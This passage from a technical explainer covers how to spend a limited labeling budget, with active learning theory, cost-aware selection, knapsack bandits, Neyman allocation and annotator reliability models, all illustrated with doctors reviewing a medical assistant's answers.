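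Across both settings, ParBaLS was best or statistically close to the best in all 24 comparisons with other Bayesian methods. It was in this top group in 20 of 24 comparisons with simpler rules, but choosing the examples with the least confident predictions beat it on most of the tasks that separate one class of images from the rest. Hu and Mussmann leave the reason open. One possibility is that an image usually contains enough information to determine its label, so low confidence on these tasks reflects the model's ignorance and rarely noise in the labels. Doctors judging medical answers disagree more often, which should favor methods that distinguish ignorance from noise.

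### What a fixed batch gives up

Even the best batch has a disadvantage, because no answer in it can influence the choice of another item in the batch. The disadvantage was small in the digit experiment, where BatchBALD with batches of ten performed close to labeling one image at a time.

The loss is larger in the release decision. Suppose two models await release, each with a 0.02 probability of a flaw, and the company can buy three reviews. If it has to assign all three in advance, its best choice is to use them all on one model, for a value of 0.442. If it can see the first review before assigning the other two, it gives them to the same model when the first review raises a flag, and to the second model when the review is clean, which happens 88.6% of the time. The three reviews are then worth 0.795.

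How much value a batch fixed in advance can lose depends on whether the items' outcomes are related. Al-Thani and colleagues cite a proof that, when outcomes are independent and the value is submodular, a fixed batch can achieve at least 63% of the best adaptive policy's value. There is no such guarantee when outcomes are related, and *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) shows that too few rounds of labeling can make it impossible to achieve any constant share of the adaptive value. But the number of rounds needed to come close to the full greedy guarantee grows only polylogarithmically (as a power of a logarithm), so a buyer can recover most of that guarantee without waiting for each label before choosing the next.

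## How many labels can careful selection save?

The guarantees for greedy selection compare it with the best choice of the same number of labels, so they don't show how many labels careful selection saves compared with random selection. Learning theorists have studied that question mostly for classifiers, which are rules that sort items into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable answers.

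*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) measures the number of labels needed by label complexity. This is the smallest number with which some policy can, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a classifier whose error rate is at most ε above that of the best rule in a given family. The same policy must succeed in every situation the assumptions allow. Unlabeled items count as free, which suits a company with 10,000 stored answers and a few expensive doctors to label them.

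### A threshold on a line

Suppose an automated checker gives each answer a risk score, and doctors reject every answer whose score is above an unknown cutoff. The company wants a rule that misclassifies at most 0.1% of answers, so ε = 0.001. If it labels randomly chosen answers, it learns only that the cutoff lies between the riskiest accepted answer and the safest rejected one. The size of that gap is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the company needs on the order of 1/ε, or 1,000, labels.

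*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) describes the alternative. The company sorts about 1,000 unlabeled answers by score and asks a doctor about the middle one. If it is acceptable, so are all the answers with lower scores, and the company next asks about the middle of the upper half. This binary search finds the cutoff with about log₂(1,000), or 10, labels. For ε of one in a million, it takes 20 labels instead of a million. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) still presents this as the standard example of how many labels active learning can save.

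The ten labels are enough only if a clean cutoff exists. Without that assumption, the company would need to check the classifier on about 3,000 randomly chosen answers, and find no mistakes, to confirm with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%. Testing the classifier can therefore take far more labels than selection saved in training it.

### Where selection saves almost nothing

A small change to the problem can eliminate the saving. Suppose the answers are divided by patient age into 1,000 bands, each with 0.1% of the answers, and the assistant gives wrong doses in one unknown band and is right in all the others. A label shows only whether its own band is faulty, so any policy needs about 500 labels for an even chance of finding the faulty one. Dasgupta uses this construction to show that the number of labels needed can grow as 1/ε however the buyer chooses them.

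The number of labels that selection saves depends on the size of the faulty band. If the band contains 10% of the answers, random labeling finds a wrong answer after about ten labels on average, and two binary searches then locate the band's edges with about ten labels each. If it contains 0.1%, finding the first wrong answer takes about 1,000 labels. Selection is therefore least useful against rare failures, unless the buyer has some idea where to look.

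Hanneke (2012) proved in *Activized Learning* that with clean labels, active learning eventually needs fewer labels than random labeling in every nontrivial case. This is compatible with Dasgupta's example because "eventually" means that ε shrinks while the faulty band stays the same size. If the band contains 0.1% of the answers and ε is one in a million, active learning needs about 1,000 labels to find the band and 40 to locate its edges, while random labeling needs about a million. A company that would accept an error rate of 0.1% gains almost nothing from active learning.

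A larger pool can sometimes replace labels. In another of Dasgupta's examples, a small share τ of the pool consists of unusual items that every troublesome rule divides in half. A binary search on those items locates the faulty region, and the number of labels needed falls back to the order of log(1/ε). But the pool must contain at least on the order of 1/τ items to include any of the unusual ones.

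Buyers can also write their own items, as when a tester makes up questions for the assistant. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies this for linear rules with noisy labels. The number of labels still includes a term on the order of 1/p or 1/ε, whichever is smaller, where p is the share of items in the rarer class, so finding the first example of a rare failure still takes many labels.

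Hanneke and Yang summarize the difference between easy and hard families in one number, the star number. It is the size of the largest set of items in which each item has an alternative rule that disagrees with a single central rule on that item and no other in the set. If the central rule is right, each label can eliminate only one alternative. In the dosing example, the central rule is "no faulty band", each narrow band is an alternative, and the star number is infinite. For cutoffs it is 2. If every faulty band had to cover at least a tenth of the age range, the star number would be between 20 and 22.

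Hanneke and Yang proved that, with clean labels, the number of labels needed grows only with log(1/ε) if the star number is finite, and about as fast as for random labeling if it is infinite. The star number is infinite for linear rules with two or more features and for the last layer of a typical neural classifier. These are worst-case results, though, and Dasgupta cites proofs that linear rules allow exponential savings when the items are spread evenly over a sphere and the boundary passes through its center.

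### Querying only where the rules disagree

Binary search needs items in a natural order. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed a method in 1994 that works for any family of rules, as long as the labels are clean:

1. Start with every rule in the family.
2. Take the next unlabeled item. If all the remaining rules put it in the same class, record that class and buy nothing.
3. If they disagree, buy the label and discard every rule that contradicts it.
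4. Continue until the items or the budget run out, and return any remaining rule.

In the cutoff example, suppose doctors have accepted an answer with a score of 30 and rejected one with a score of 60. The remaining rules have cutoffs between 30 and 60, so the company buys labels only for answers with scores in that range. Over 1,000 answers in random order, it buys about 14 labels on average, slightly more than binary search would need.

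How well this works depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks, which the disagreement coefficient measures. Let the distance between two rules be the share of items that they classify differently. For a distance r, take all the rules within r of the best rule, and let D(r) be the share of items on which at least two of them disagree. Then

θ(r₀) = the largest value of D(r)/r over all r > r₀ (or 1, if that is larger)

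When the rules are cutoffs, those within r of the best rule lie at most r to either side of it. They disagree on at most a fraction 2r of the items, so θ = 2. As the remaining rules improve, the region that needs paid labels shrinks at the same rate.

For faulty bands, θ depends on the true band. If that band contains 10% of the answers, the rules at a distance just above 0.1 include "no faulty band" and tiny bands at every age. For every answer, some pair of these rules disagrees, so θ is about 1/0.1 = 10. If the band contains 0.1% of the answers, θ is about 1,000. In that case, every remaining rule can be at least 99.8% accurate while the company still has to pay for a label on almost any answer.

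With clean labels, the method needs roughly θ × d labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of items that the family can label in every possible way, which is 1 for cutoffs and 2 for bands. Hanneke and Yang showed that the largest θ over all distributions of items is the smaller of the star number and 1/ε.

### What noise costs

Doctors disagree, so even the best rule contradicts some fraction ν of their labels. A single label could therefore eliminate the best rule in the third step of the method. Noise-tolerant versions drop a rule only when its error rate exceeds the leading rule's by more than chance could plausibly explain. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford published the first version for arbitrary noise in 2006.

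Noise increases the number of labels needed, and no method can avoid this entirely. Suppose doctors are unanimous about 80% of the answers and split 52.5% to 47.5% on the rest, which all concern one treatment. Even the best rule errs on about 10% of the answers, so ν is about 0.1. A rule that follows the minority view on this treatment has an extra error of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. To avoid that error, the company has to find out which view has the majority, and detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes on the order of 1/0.05² = 400 labels. If the split is 50.25% to 49.75%, the extra error is only 0.001, but finding the majority takes on the order of 40,000 labels.

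Selection still helps, because the buyer can spend every label on the disputed treatment, while only one in five random labels would go to it. In general, the best possible policy needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels, and random labeling needs on the order of (ν + ε)/ε². The table compares both with the clean cutoff example. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the family, so it shows only how the numbers scale.

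| Extra error ε | Clean labels, random | Clean labels, binary search | ν = 0.1, random | ν = 0.1, lower limit with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 7 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 101,000 | 10,000 |

With noise, cutting ε by a factor of ten multiplies the number of labels needed by about a hundred, whether or not the buyer selects them. Hanneke and Yang credit this observation to Kääriäinen (2006). Selection reduces the number of labels by at most a factor of roughly 1/ν, where ν is the best rule's error rate. That factor is about ten here and would be only 2.5 if the best rule erred 40% of the time.

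The company can avoid most of these labels by accepting an extra error about as large as ν. The term ν²/ε² is then about 1, and easy families allow logarithmic label counts again. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, give a method that reaches an error of this order. If any policy can do so with m labels, theirs uses m times the logarithm of the number of rules, up to a constant. They also proved that improving on that logarithmic factor is NP-hard in general.

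The classifier can also decline to decide. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) proposes a method that abstains only on items whose labels are close to a coin toss, and finds that this reduces the number of labels needed by an exponential factor. In the example, the classifier would leave the disputed treatment to a doctor. The company would save the thousands of labels needed to find out which side of a nearly even split was slightly larger, but it would have to pay for a doctor's time whenever the treatment came up.

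### Does selection always help when labels are noisy?

Until recently, the known guarantees for arbitrary noise were proportional to ν²/ε² times the disagreement coefficient, θ. If θ is as large as 1/ν, the product is ν/ε², which is no better than random labeling. The guarantees therefore showed a saving only for families and data with a small θ, and researchers didn't know whether careful selection could help with the rest.

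Hanneke and Yang removed the multiplier for what they call benign noise, where the best rule in the family agrees with the majority of doctors on every item. Their method groups similar items and collects labels within a group until the majority is clear. If that takes too many labels, it stops and skips the group, since a wrong verdict on a nearly even split adds little error. With ν = 0.1 and ε of 0.01 or less, careful selection then cuts the number of labels by a factor of about ten for every family with a finite VC dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors. The differences between easy and hard families disappear because overcoming the noise takes more labels than searching does.

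In practice, a classifier may be wrong about a whole type of answer because its features leave out something that doctors notice. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) covers this case too. Its algorithm removes the multiplier from the leading term of the label count, making that term smaller than the count for random labeling by a factor proportional to ν. This improvement holds for every family of rules, which settles a question that Hanneke says has driven two decades of research.

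The leading term is the part that dominates when ε is very small, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a tenfold saving on a budget of 300 labels. The logarithms can outweigh the saving. Hanneke and Yang's upper bounds include a logarithm raised to a power of up to four, a factor that could be about 3,300 for a simple family with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. They expect better proofs to reduce this factor. For now, the theory is more useful for predicting when selection will help than for setting a budget.

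### Experiments with classifiers

The benefit also varies widely in experiments. In Hu and Mussmann's tests, selection helped far more on satellite images than on airline passengers' satisfaction. The theory would predict this if satisfaction is noisier than the content of an image, which seems likely, but they didn't test that explanation.

For text, developers can train a small classifier on embeddings, the numerical representations that a language model produces. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (2025) compares selection strategies in this setting. It keeps the language model frozen because retraining a large one in each round takes a lot of computation and would make the results depend on the training recipe. Its main conclusion is that the quality of the embeddings determines which strategy succeeds. A buyer therefore can't assume a strategy that did well with one language model will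 do well with another.

*Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (2025) reports more consistent gains on optimization problems from software engineering. Most of the improvement came from fewer than 30 labels, and random selection was never the method that most often ranked first. But the goal was to find one good option among thousands, which doesn't require accurate predictions about the rest. Oh and colleagues found little benefit over random selection for preference pairs, but they leave open whether this holds for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

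### Google's 10,000-fold reduction

Google Research (2025) announced on August 7 a 10,000-fold reduction in training data for classifying content. An outside summary, also titled *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), describes the procedure. A language model first labels a large pool of items with few or no examples to guide it. An algorithm then clusters the items and looks for places where the model's positive and negative labels overlap. Human experts label these confusing cases, the developers fine-tune the model on the experts' labels, and the cycle repeats until the model's agreement with the experts stops improving.

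In the experiment, the baseline model learned from about 100,000 crowd-sourced labels, while the new procedure used 250 to 450 expert labels over five or six rounds, a reduction of between 220 and 400 times. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, agreement with the experts was 55% to 65% higher with the new procedure. The 10,000-fold figure is the upper end of what Google reports from its production systems.

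The measure of agreement was Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each flag 5% of items at random, they agree on 90.5% of them, and κ is about 0. If they still flag 5% each but agree on 95% of items, κ is 0.47. Correcting for chance agreement is sensible when violations are rare, but it means a 60% rise in κ can correspond to a small rise in the share of items on which the model and the experts agree.

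The experiment changed both how the developers chose the items and who labeled them, so it can't show how much selection saved. Experts also set the standard in the final test, which favors a model trained on expert labels. If crowd workers and experts systematically disagree on 10% of items, a model that learns the crowd's judgments perfectly will be wrong on 10% by the experts' standard, whether it has 100,000 labels or 100 million. The experiment didn't include a model trained on 250 to 450 expert labels for randomly chosen items, so it doesn't rule out that most of the improvement came from better labels.

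The procedure may still save money. Even if an expert label costs 100 times as much as a crowd label, 450 expert labels cost less than half as much as 100,000 crowd labels. But the procedure uses the first model's labels to find confusing cases, so, like BALD, it can miss violations that the model confidently labels as acceptable.

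## How should the budget be split when labels differ in cost?

Most of the policies so far treat every label as using the same amount of the budget. In practice, a doctor may need one minute to judge an answer about opening hours and half an hour to check a treatment plan. The number of labels that a budget in hours covers therefore depends heavily on the items, even with a single annotator.

### Value per unit of cost

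The usual approach is to divide each label's expected value by its cost and buy the label with the highest ratio. Another is to subtract the cost from the value, as Kapoor and colleagues did in dollars. *Towards Anytime Active Learning* (Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic, 2013) ranks documents by the value of information minus λ times the cost, where λ converts annotation effort into classification error.

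The subtraction rule works only if λ is right. Suppose a short review is worth 1 unit and takes half an hour, while a long review is worth 5 units and takes four hours. If the buyer sets λ at 1 unit per hour, the long review has a net value of 1 and a short one only 0.5, so the buyer picks the long one. But four hours of short reviews would be worth 8 units. At λ = 1.5, the long review has a net value of −1 and a short one 0.25, so the buyer correctly picks the short one. The right λ is the value of one more hour spent as well as possible, which economists call the shadow price of an hour.

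Choosing by the ratio doesn't require λ, but it can fail badly when one label would take up most of the budget. Suppose the company has ten hours of a specialist's time, which it could use for a one-hour spot check worth 2 units or a ten-hour full audit worth 10. The spot check is worth more per hour, so the company does it first. That leaves too little time for the audit, and the company ends up with 2 units instead of 10.

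A simple safeguard is to compare the ratio rule's purchases with the single most valuable purchase the budget allows, and take the better of the two. If values add up, this achieves at least half of the best possible total. The purchases ranked up to and including the first one that doesn't fit cost more than the budget and have the best ratios, so together they are worth at least as much as any affordable set. Either the earlier purchases or the one that didn't fit must therefore be worth at least half of their combined value. Finding the exact best set is NP-hard, as the knapsack argument for unequal costs showed.

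By the same argument, the ratio rule loses at most the value of one label. With a few hundred labels of a few minutes each, that loss is negligible. But the safeguard doesn't solve the two-review problem, because a label with no value by itself has a ratio of zero no matter how little time it takes.

### How long labels really take

Calculating a value-to-cost ratio requires a cost for each item, and buyers often use a stand-in such as length. In their 2013 experiments, Ramirez-Loaiza and colleagues measured cost in words and interrupted simulated experts partway through a document to ask for a label. In one experiment, a classifier trained on labels from the first ten words of each document reached about the same accuracy after 5,000 words of reading as the traditional approach did after 25,000.

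A year later, Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic (2014) timed real people in *Anytime Active Learning*. Five people sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and three sorted online posts by whether they were about aviation or cars. They saw only the first part of each text and could answer "I don't know". The last column for each type of text can be calculated from the other two.

| Words shown | Reviews: seconds | Reviews: "don't know" | Reviews: usable labels per hour | Posts: seconds | Posts: "don't know" | Posts: usable labels per hour |
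|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 53% | 297 | 5.2 | 50% | 346 |
| 25 | 8.2 | 33% | 294 | 6.5 | 38% | 343 |
| 50 | 10.9 | 24% | 251 | 7.6 | 42% | 275 |
| 75 | 15.9 | 12% | 199 | 9.1 | 22% | 309 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 13% | 188 | 10.3 | 13% | 304 |

Labeling a text with ten times as many words took about three times as long for reviews and twice as long for posts. A buyer who judges savings by word count will therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of showing less text. Cutting reviews from 100 words to 10 removes 90% of the words but yields only 1.6 times as many usable labels per hour.

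Ramirez-Loaiza and colleagues used these times to train classifiers with simulated annotators, and some of the saving remained. After one hour of labeling film reviews, the classifier ranked a random positive review above a random negative one 79.2% of the time with 25-word excerpts and 75.2% with 100-word excerpts. For posts, 50 words worked best. A policy that predicted the chance of a "don't know" and divided each label's expected usefulness by the time it would take did at least as well as the best fixed length, without knowing that length in advance. The simulation assumed that every label given was correct. That may be reasonable for the topic of a post, but a doctor who sees only the first 25 words of a medical answer could miss a lethal dose in the last line and mislabel the answer.

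These times are averages, and the time for a single item varies widely and is hard to predict. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, reported that careful selection reached 96.5% accuracy in tagging words with 77% fewer hours than random selection, but they calculated the hours with a cost model. With real annotation times, the savings have ranged from none to about half.

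Errors in predicted cost do particular harm to a ratio rule because it tends to select items whose cost has been underestimated. Suppose twenty equally valuable items all take ten minutes to label, but the company expects half of them to take five minutes and the rest fifteen. With 50 minutes available, it picks the ten items it expects to be quick but finishes only five, as many as it would have finished by picking at random.

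### Several budgets at once

A company may run short of doctors' time, money and calendar days at different moments. The standard model for this is bandits with knapsacks, which Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins introduced in 2013. As Sankararaman and Slivkins describe it in *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis* (2020), each pull earns a reward, as in an ordinary bandit problem, but also uses up a random amount of each resource, and the average amount is unknown at the start. Time is one of the resources. Sampling stops after T rounds or when any resource runs out, and the goal is to maximize total reward.

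Suppose a company has 1,000 answers to send to patients and 2,000 minutes of doctors' time to catch bad ones. A quick look takes one minute and catches a bad answer 2% of the time. A full review takes five minutes and catches one 6% of the time.

| Plan | Expected bad answers caught | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| Quick look at all 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Full review of 400, none of the rest | 24 | 2,000 |
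| Quick look at 750, full review of 250 | 30 | 2,000 |

The quick look catches more per minute, but a company that ranked the options by that ratio would run out of answers with half its minutes unspent. The best plan is a mixture, which a linear program can find. If xₐ is the share of rounds spent on option a, r(a) its average reward, cⱼ(a) its average use of resource j, and Bⱼ the stock of that resource, the program is

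maximize Σₐ xₐ r(a), subject to Σₐ xₐ = 1 and Σₐ xₐ cⱼ(a) ≤ Bⱼ/T for every j

where doing nothing is one of the options. T times the program's value is at least the expected reward of any policy, even one that knows all the averages, so it serves as the benchmark.

The program also yields a shadow price for each resource. Here another minute is worth 0.01 catches, and so is another answer in the queue. After subtracting the value of the minutes it takes, a quick look is worth 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 catches and a full review is worth 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01 catches, so the two options tie at these shadow prices.

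A company that doesn't know the averages can learn the prices as it goes. A primal–dual algorithm keeps a running price for each resource and picks the arm with the highest estimated reward relative to the total price of the resources it uses. After each pull, it raises the prices of the resources that the pull used. If a resource is running out fast, its price rises and the algorithm shifts toward arms that use less of it. Sankararaman and Slivkins analyze a different algorithm, which solves the linear program again in every round, using optimistic estimates of the rewards and costs.

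Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins proved that the best possible worst-case guarantee is

OPT − E[total reward] = Õ( √(K × OPT) + OPT × √(K/B) )

where OPT is the expected reward of the best policy, K the number of arms, and B the smallest stock, in units such that no pull uses more than one. The Õ hides constants and logarithms. In words, the loss grows with the square root of the achievable reward, plus a share of that reward that shrinks as the smallest stock grows. For the queue, K = 2, OPT is about 30, and B is 2,000/5 = 400, so the formula gives 7.7 + 2.1, or about a third of the possible catches. With ten times as many answers and minutes, it gives about a tenth.

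Sankararaman and Slivkins show that the loss can grow much more slowly, as the logarithm of T, if there is only one resource besides time and the best plan uses a single arm. They also prove that if either condition fails, the loss typically grows at least as fast as √T. The queue fails the second condition because its best plan is a mixture of arms.

Doctors' time usually becomes available week by week, so the company can't use it all at the start. Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025), in *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks*, require that total spending never exceed a fixed amount per round so far. If the queue's limit is an average of two minutes per answer so far, the company needs three quick looks to save enough time for one full review, which produces the same three-to-one mixture. Their algorithm spends slightly less than the limit, because a policy that stays right at the limit often has to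 skip a round.

All these models maximize cumulative reward, which suits the queue but not labels that serve a later decision. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) draw this distinction in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, contrasting knapsack bandits with their own goal of minimizing error after the last label. Defining each label's reward as its value of information doesn't solve the problem, because that value changes with every label bought, while the knapsack model assumes that each arm's average reward stays the same.

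### Paying to see the outcome

In a bandit problem, every pull reveals its reward. In label-efficient prediction, the policy acts on every item but must spend part of the budget to check whether an action was correct. Suppose the company has three automated checkers and, for each of 10,000 answers, follows the verdict of one of them. A doctor's label shows which checkers were right, and the company can afford 300 such labels.

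A standard method is to buy labels at random, here with a probability of 3% per answer. This uses 300 labels on average, so a strict limit requires a slightly lower probability. For each label it buys, the company adds 1/0.03, or about 33, to the score of every checker that was wrong, which makes the scores unbiased estimates of the checkers' total errors. For each answer, the company picks a checker at random, with probability proportional to e^(−η × score), where η controls how quickly the company abandons a checker that makes mistakes.

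With N checkers, n answers and m labels, the company's expected errors exceed those of the best checker by at most

ln(N)/η + η × n²/(2m)

The first term comes from not knowing at the start which checker is best, and the second from noise in the scores. With the best choice of η, the terms sum to n√(2 ln(N)/m). For the company, that is about 860 extra errors, or 8.6 per 100 answers. The excess per answer depends on the number of labels, not the number of answers, and halving it takes four times as many labels.

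This guarantee doesn't require the answers to resemble one another or arrive in random order. The company can also label only the answers on which the checkers disagree but, as with BALD, it then won't discover the mistakes that the checkers share.

### Neyman's rule

Buyers often use labels to measure something, such as the share of acceptable answers in each of several topics. If a single label within a topic has variance A and the topic gets n labels, its estimate has an expected squared error of A/n. Let w be the topic's importance and c the cost of each label in it. The buyer wants to minimize the sum of wA/n over all topics while keeping total spending, the sum of cn, within the budget B.

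One more label in a topic reduces its term by about wA/n², or wA/(cn²) per unit of cost. If this ratio were higher in one topic than in another, moving money to that topic would reduce the total error. At the best split the ratios are equal, so

n is proportional to √(wA/c)

This is Neyman's 1934 rule, adjusted for importance and cost. Always buying the label with the highest value per unit of cost leads to the same split, because each label is a small part of the budget and the value of an additional label falls smoothly as labels accumulate.

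This example has two topics with equal weights, variances of 0.24 and 0.04, and a budget of 1,000. For yes-or-no labels, these variances mean that about 60% of the answers are acceptable in the first topic and about 96% in the second. The table compares Neyman's rule with buying the same number of labels in each topic.

| Cost per label, harder and easier topic | Equal numbers | Neyman's rule | Reduction in summed error |
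|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 500 and 500 | 710 and 290 | 15% |
| 4 and 1 | 200 and 200 | 208 and 169 | 0.6% |
| 1 and 4 | 200 and 200 | 551 and 112 | 43% |

When the harder topic also costs more to label, the extra variance and the extra cost nearly cancel, so buying equal numbers of labels in each topic is almost ideal. This is probably common with expert labels, since difficult answers tend to take longer to judge. Splitting the money equally would instead buy 125 labels in the harder topic and 500 in the easier one, and the summed error would be 44% above the minimum.

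Moderate departures from the rule increase the error only slightly. With equal costs, a split of 600 and 400 gives an error only 5% above the minimum. The company therefore needs only rough estimates of the variances.

The weights matter more when failures are rare. A topic in which one answer in 1,000 is dangerous has a variance of about 0.001, so with equal weights and costs it gets about one label for every fifteen in the topic with variance 0.24. It gets so few because the rule minimizes absolute error, and an estimate of zero dangerous answers would be off by only 0.1 percentage points. To get as many labels as the other topic, it would need 240 times the weight.

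### Learning the variances while spending

The company doesn't know the variances before it buys labels. A pilot study could estimate them but would use part of the budget. Ye and colleagues instead update the estimates after every label.

They also reduce the variances with cheap predictions from a language model, using a method called prediction-powered inference. The model predicts the human label for every item in a large pool, and a smaller set of human labels corrects the average prediction. The method multiplies each prediction F by a fraction λ, so Neyman's rule uses the variance of the residual Y − λF, where Y is the human label. At the best λ, a correlation of 0.8 between labels and predictions cuts a variance of 0.24 to 0.24 × (1 − 0.8²), or 0.086.

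The policy starts with three labels for each question. It then repeatedly picks the question with the highest value of w(Â + bonus)/(cn²), where Â is the current estimate of the residual variance and the bonus is larger for questions with few labels. The bonus keeps a misleading early estimate from deciding the allocation. If 5% of a topic's answers are bad, the first three labels will all be "acceptable" 86% of the time, making their estimated variance zero. Without the bonus, the policy might then never label that topic again.

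Ye and colleagues simulated 100 questions with very different variances. With 2,000 labels, their policy's summed variance was 3.4% above that of an oracle that knew the true variances, while an even split's was 36.4% above. The policy needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than the even split to reach the same estimation error.

The real data came from a survey with 68 multiple-choice questions, each with 651 to 2,058 respondents. GPT-4.1-mini predicted each person's answers from their profile, and the residual variances ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. Ye and colleagues drew labels from the existing responses instead of using live annotators.

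| Labels | Gap to the oracle in summed variance, learned policy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 2,000 | 2.1% |
| 4,000 | 1.2% |

The even split stayed about 10% above the oracle, which left little to gain. The policy saved at most 4.5% of the labels, measured by the actual error of the estimates. With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the even split was more accurate than the policy.

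The shortfall at small budgets came mainly from the 25 yes-or-no questions. If early answers to a question happen to be nearly unanimous, the estimated variance is too low and the estimated share is also wrong. The policy then buys few further labels for that question, although more labels would help correct the error. A company with 300 yes-or-no labels spread over many topics would face the same problem and should probably divide them evenly, unless it has good reason to expect large differences between topics.

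The policy reduced error more when the survey questions differed in importance and cost. Ye and colleagues assigned made-up weights and prices to the questions. Compared with an even split, the policy reduced error by up to 18% when one factor varied, and by up to 40% when importance, cost and difficulty varied together.

### Demonstrations or judgments?

Developers also divide annotation budgets between stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to imitate example answers. In the reinforcement-learning stage that follows, it learns from comparisons between answers or from scores. Writing a good answer usually takes longer than comparing two, so an example answer usually costs more than a comparison.

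*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests how precisely developers need to choose the split. The researchers trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following, summarization and helpfulness, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples. For each budget, they gave 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples to fine-tuning and the rest to the second stage, which was mostly direct preference optimization.

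For most tasks, the splits that achieved at least 90% of the best performance covered 55% to 75% of the possible range. That threshold is generous, though. If the best split solves 80% of the problems, one that solves 72% still meets it.

Splits that worked well for small models usually worked for larger ones too. Wang and colleagues propose testing the five splits on the smallest model in a family and taking the midpoint of those within 5% of the best. In their runs, the chosen split was also within 5% of the best on the larger model 94.3% of the time. The near-optimal range was generally wider for larger models, but they caution that this may be because 5% of a higher score is a larger absolute loss.

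They also simulated fine-tuning examples that cost two, five and ten times as much as comparisons, mainly on the mathematics task. The near-optimal range generally widened as the price difference grew. They left out the option of skipping fine-tuning, which had consistently performed worse.

The results provide little evidence about very small budgets, because performance was erratic below 5,000 examples and Wang and colleagues excluded those runs from their analysis of model size. They cite a 2025 study in which Raghavendra and colleagues found that fine-tuning works better when data are scarce. A company with only a few hundred expert hours may therefore do better to have its doctors write answers than compare them.

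## Which annotator should get which item?

A company that has divided its budget among topics or training stages still has to decide who labels each item. A specialist, a general practitioner and a crowd worker charge different fees for the same item and make mistakes at different rates.

The simplest description of those differences is the one-coin model. Annotator j gives the right label with probability pⱼ, which is unknown but the same for every item, and all mistakes are independent. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right with probability

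0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Five such annotators reach 83.7%, seven reach 87.4% and nine reach 90.1%. It takes nine of them to match one expert who is right 90% of the time, so the expert is cheaper if they charge less than nine times an annotator's fee. The number of annotators needed rises quickly as their accuracy approaches guessing, and at 60% accuracy it is about 40.

When annotators differ in accuracy, a plain majority vote discards information. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, the best rule weights each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the annotator's accuracy. The weight is 2.20 for the expert and 0.85 for a 70% annotator, so the expert outvotes two 70% annotators but not three.

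A single accuracy figure can also hide the mistakes that matter most. If 95% of an assistant's answers are acceptable, a doctor who approves every answer without reading it is right 95% of the time and never catches an unacceptable one. The two-coin model gives each annotator separate accuracy rates for acceptable and unacceptable answers. This doctor's rates are 100% and 0%, which shows that the labels carry no information.

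### Finding out who is reliable

A company can learn an annotator's accuracy by mixing in known-answer items, for which it already has the correct label. The annotator's labels on these items cost as much as any others but reveal nothing new about the items, so in bandit terms they are pure exploration. They have value only if they change whom the company hires or how much weight it gives each annotator's votes.

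Short tests are unreliable. An annotator with 70% accuracy has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten items right. The two-coin model needs even more test items, because if 5% of the answers in a pool are bad, a random sample of ten has a 60% chance of including no bad answers. The company should therefore deliberately include some bad answers in the test.

Testing annotators can also reduce the number of correct labels, because the test uses up part of the budget. Suppose a company has ten doctors, half with 90% accuracy and half with 70%, and a budget of 300 labels, where every answer counts as one label, including answers to test items. If it skips the test and divides the work evenly, it gets 240 correct labels on average. If it first gives each doctor ten known-answer items, it has 200 labels left and gets only 180 correct ones on average, even if the test identifies the better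 doctors perfectly. A test of this length produces more correct labels only if the budget is above 900.

Annotators' agreement with one another provides similar information when the correct answers are unknown. Let a = 2p − 1, so that a is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Under the one-coin model, annotators 1 and 2 agree on a share (1 + a₁a₂)/2 of the items. Suppose doctors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products of their a values are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. Doctor 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, and doctors 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time.

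The same agreement rates would arise if the doctors were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the company has to assume that they do better than chance on average. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) credits the idea of learning reliability from agreement to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 studied patients classified by several clinicians. Dawid and Skene's method alternates between estimating the right answers from the current accuracy estimates and estimating each annotator's accuracy from the current answers. It requires several annotators to label the same items, but unlike labels on known-answer items, those labels also help determine the verdicts.

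### When annotators share a mistake

All these calculations assume that annotators make independent mistakes, but doctors who learned from the same outdated guideline will make the same mistake. Suppose each annotator is still right 70% of the time, but all of them are wrong on the same 10% of items, and their mistakes on the rest are independent.

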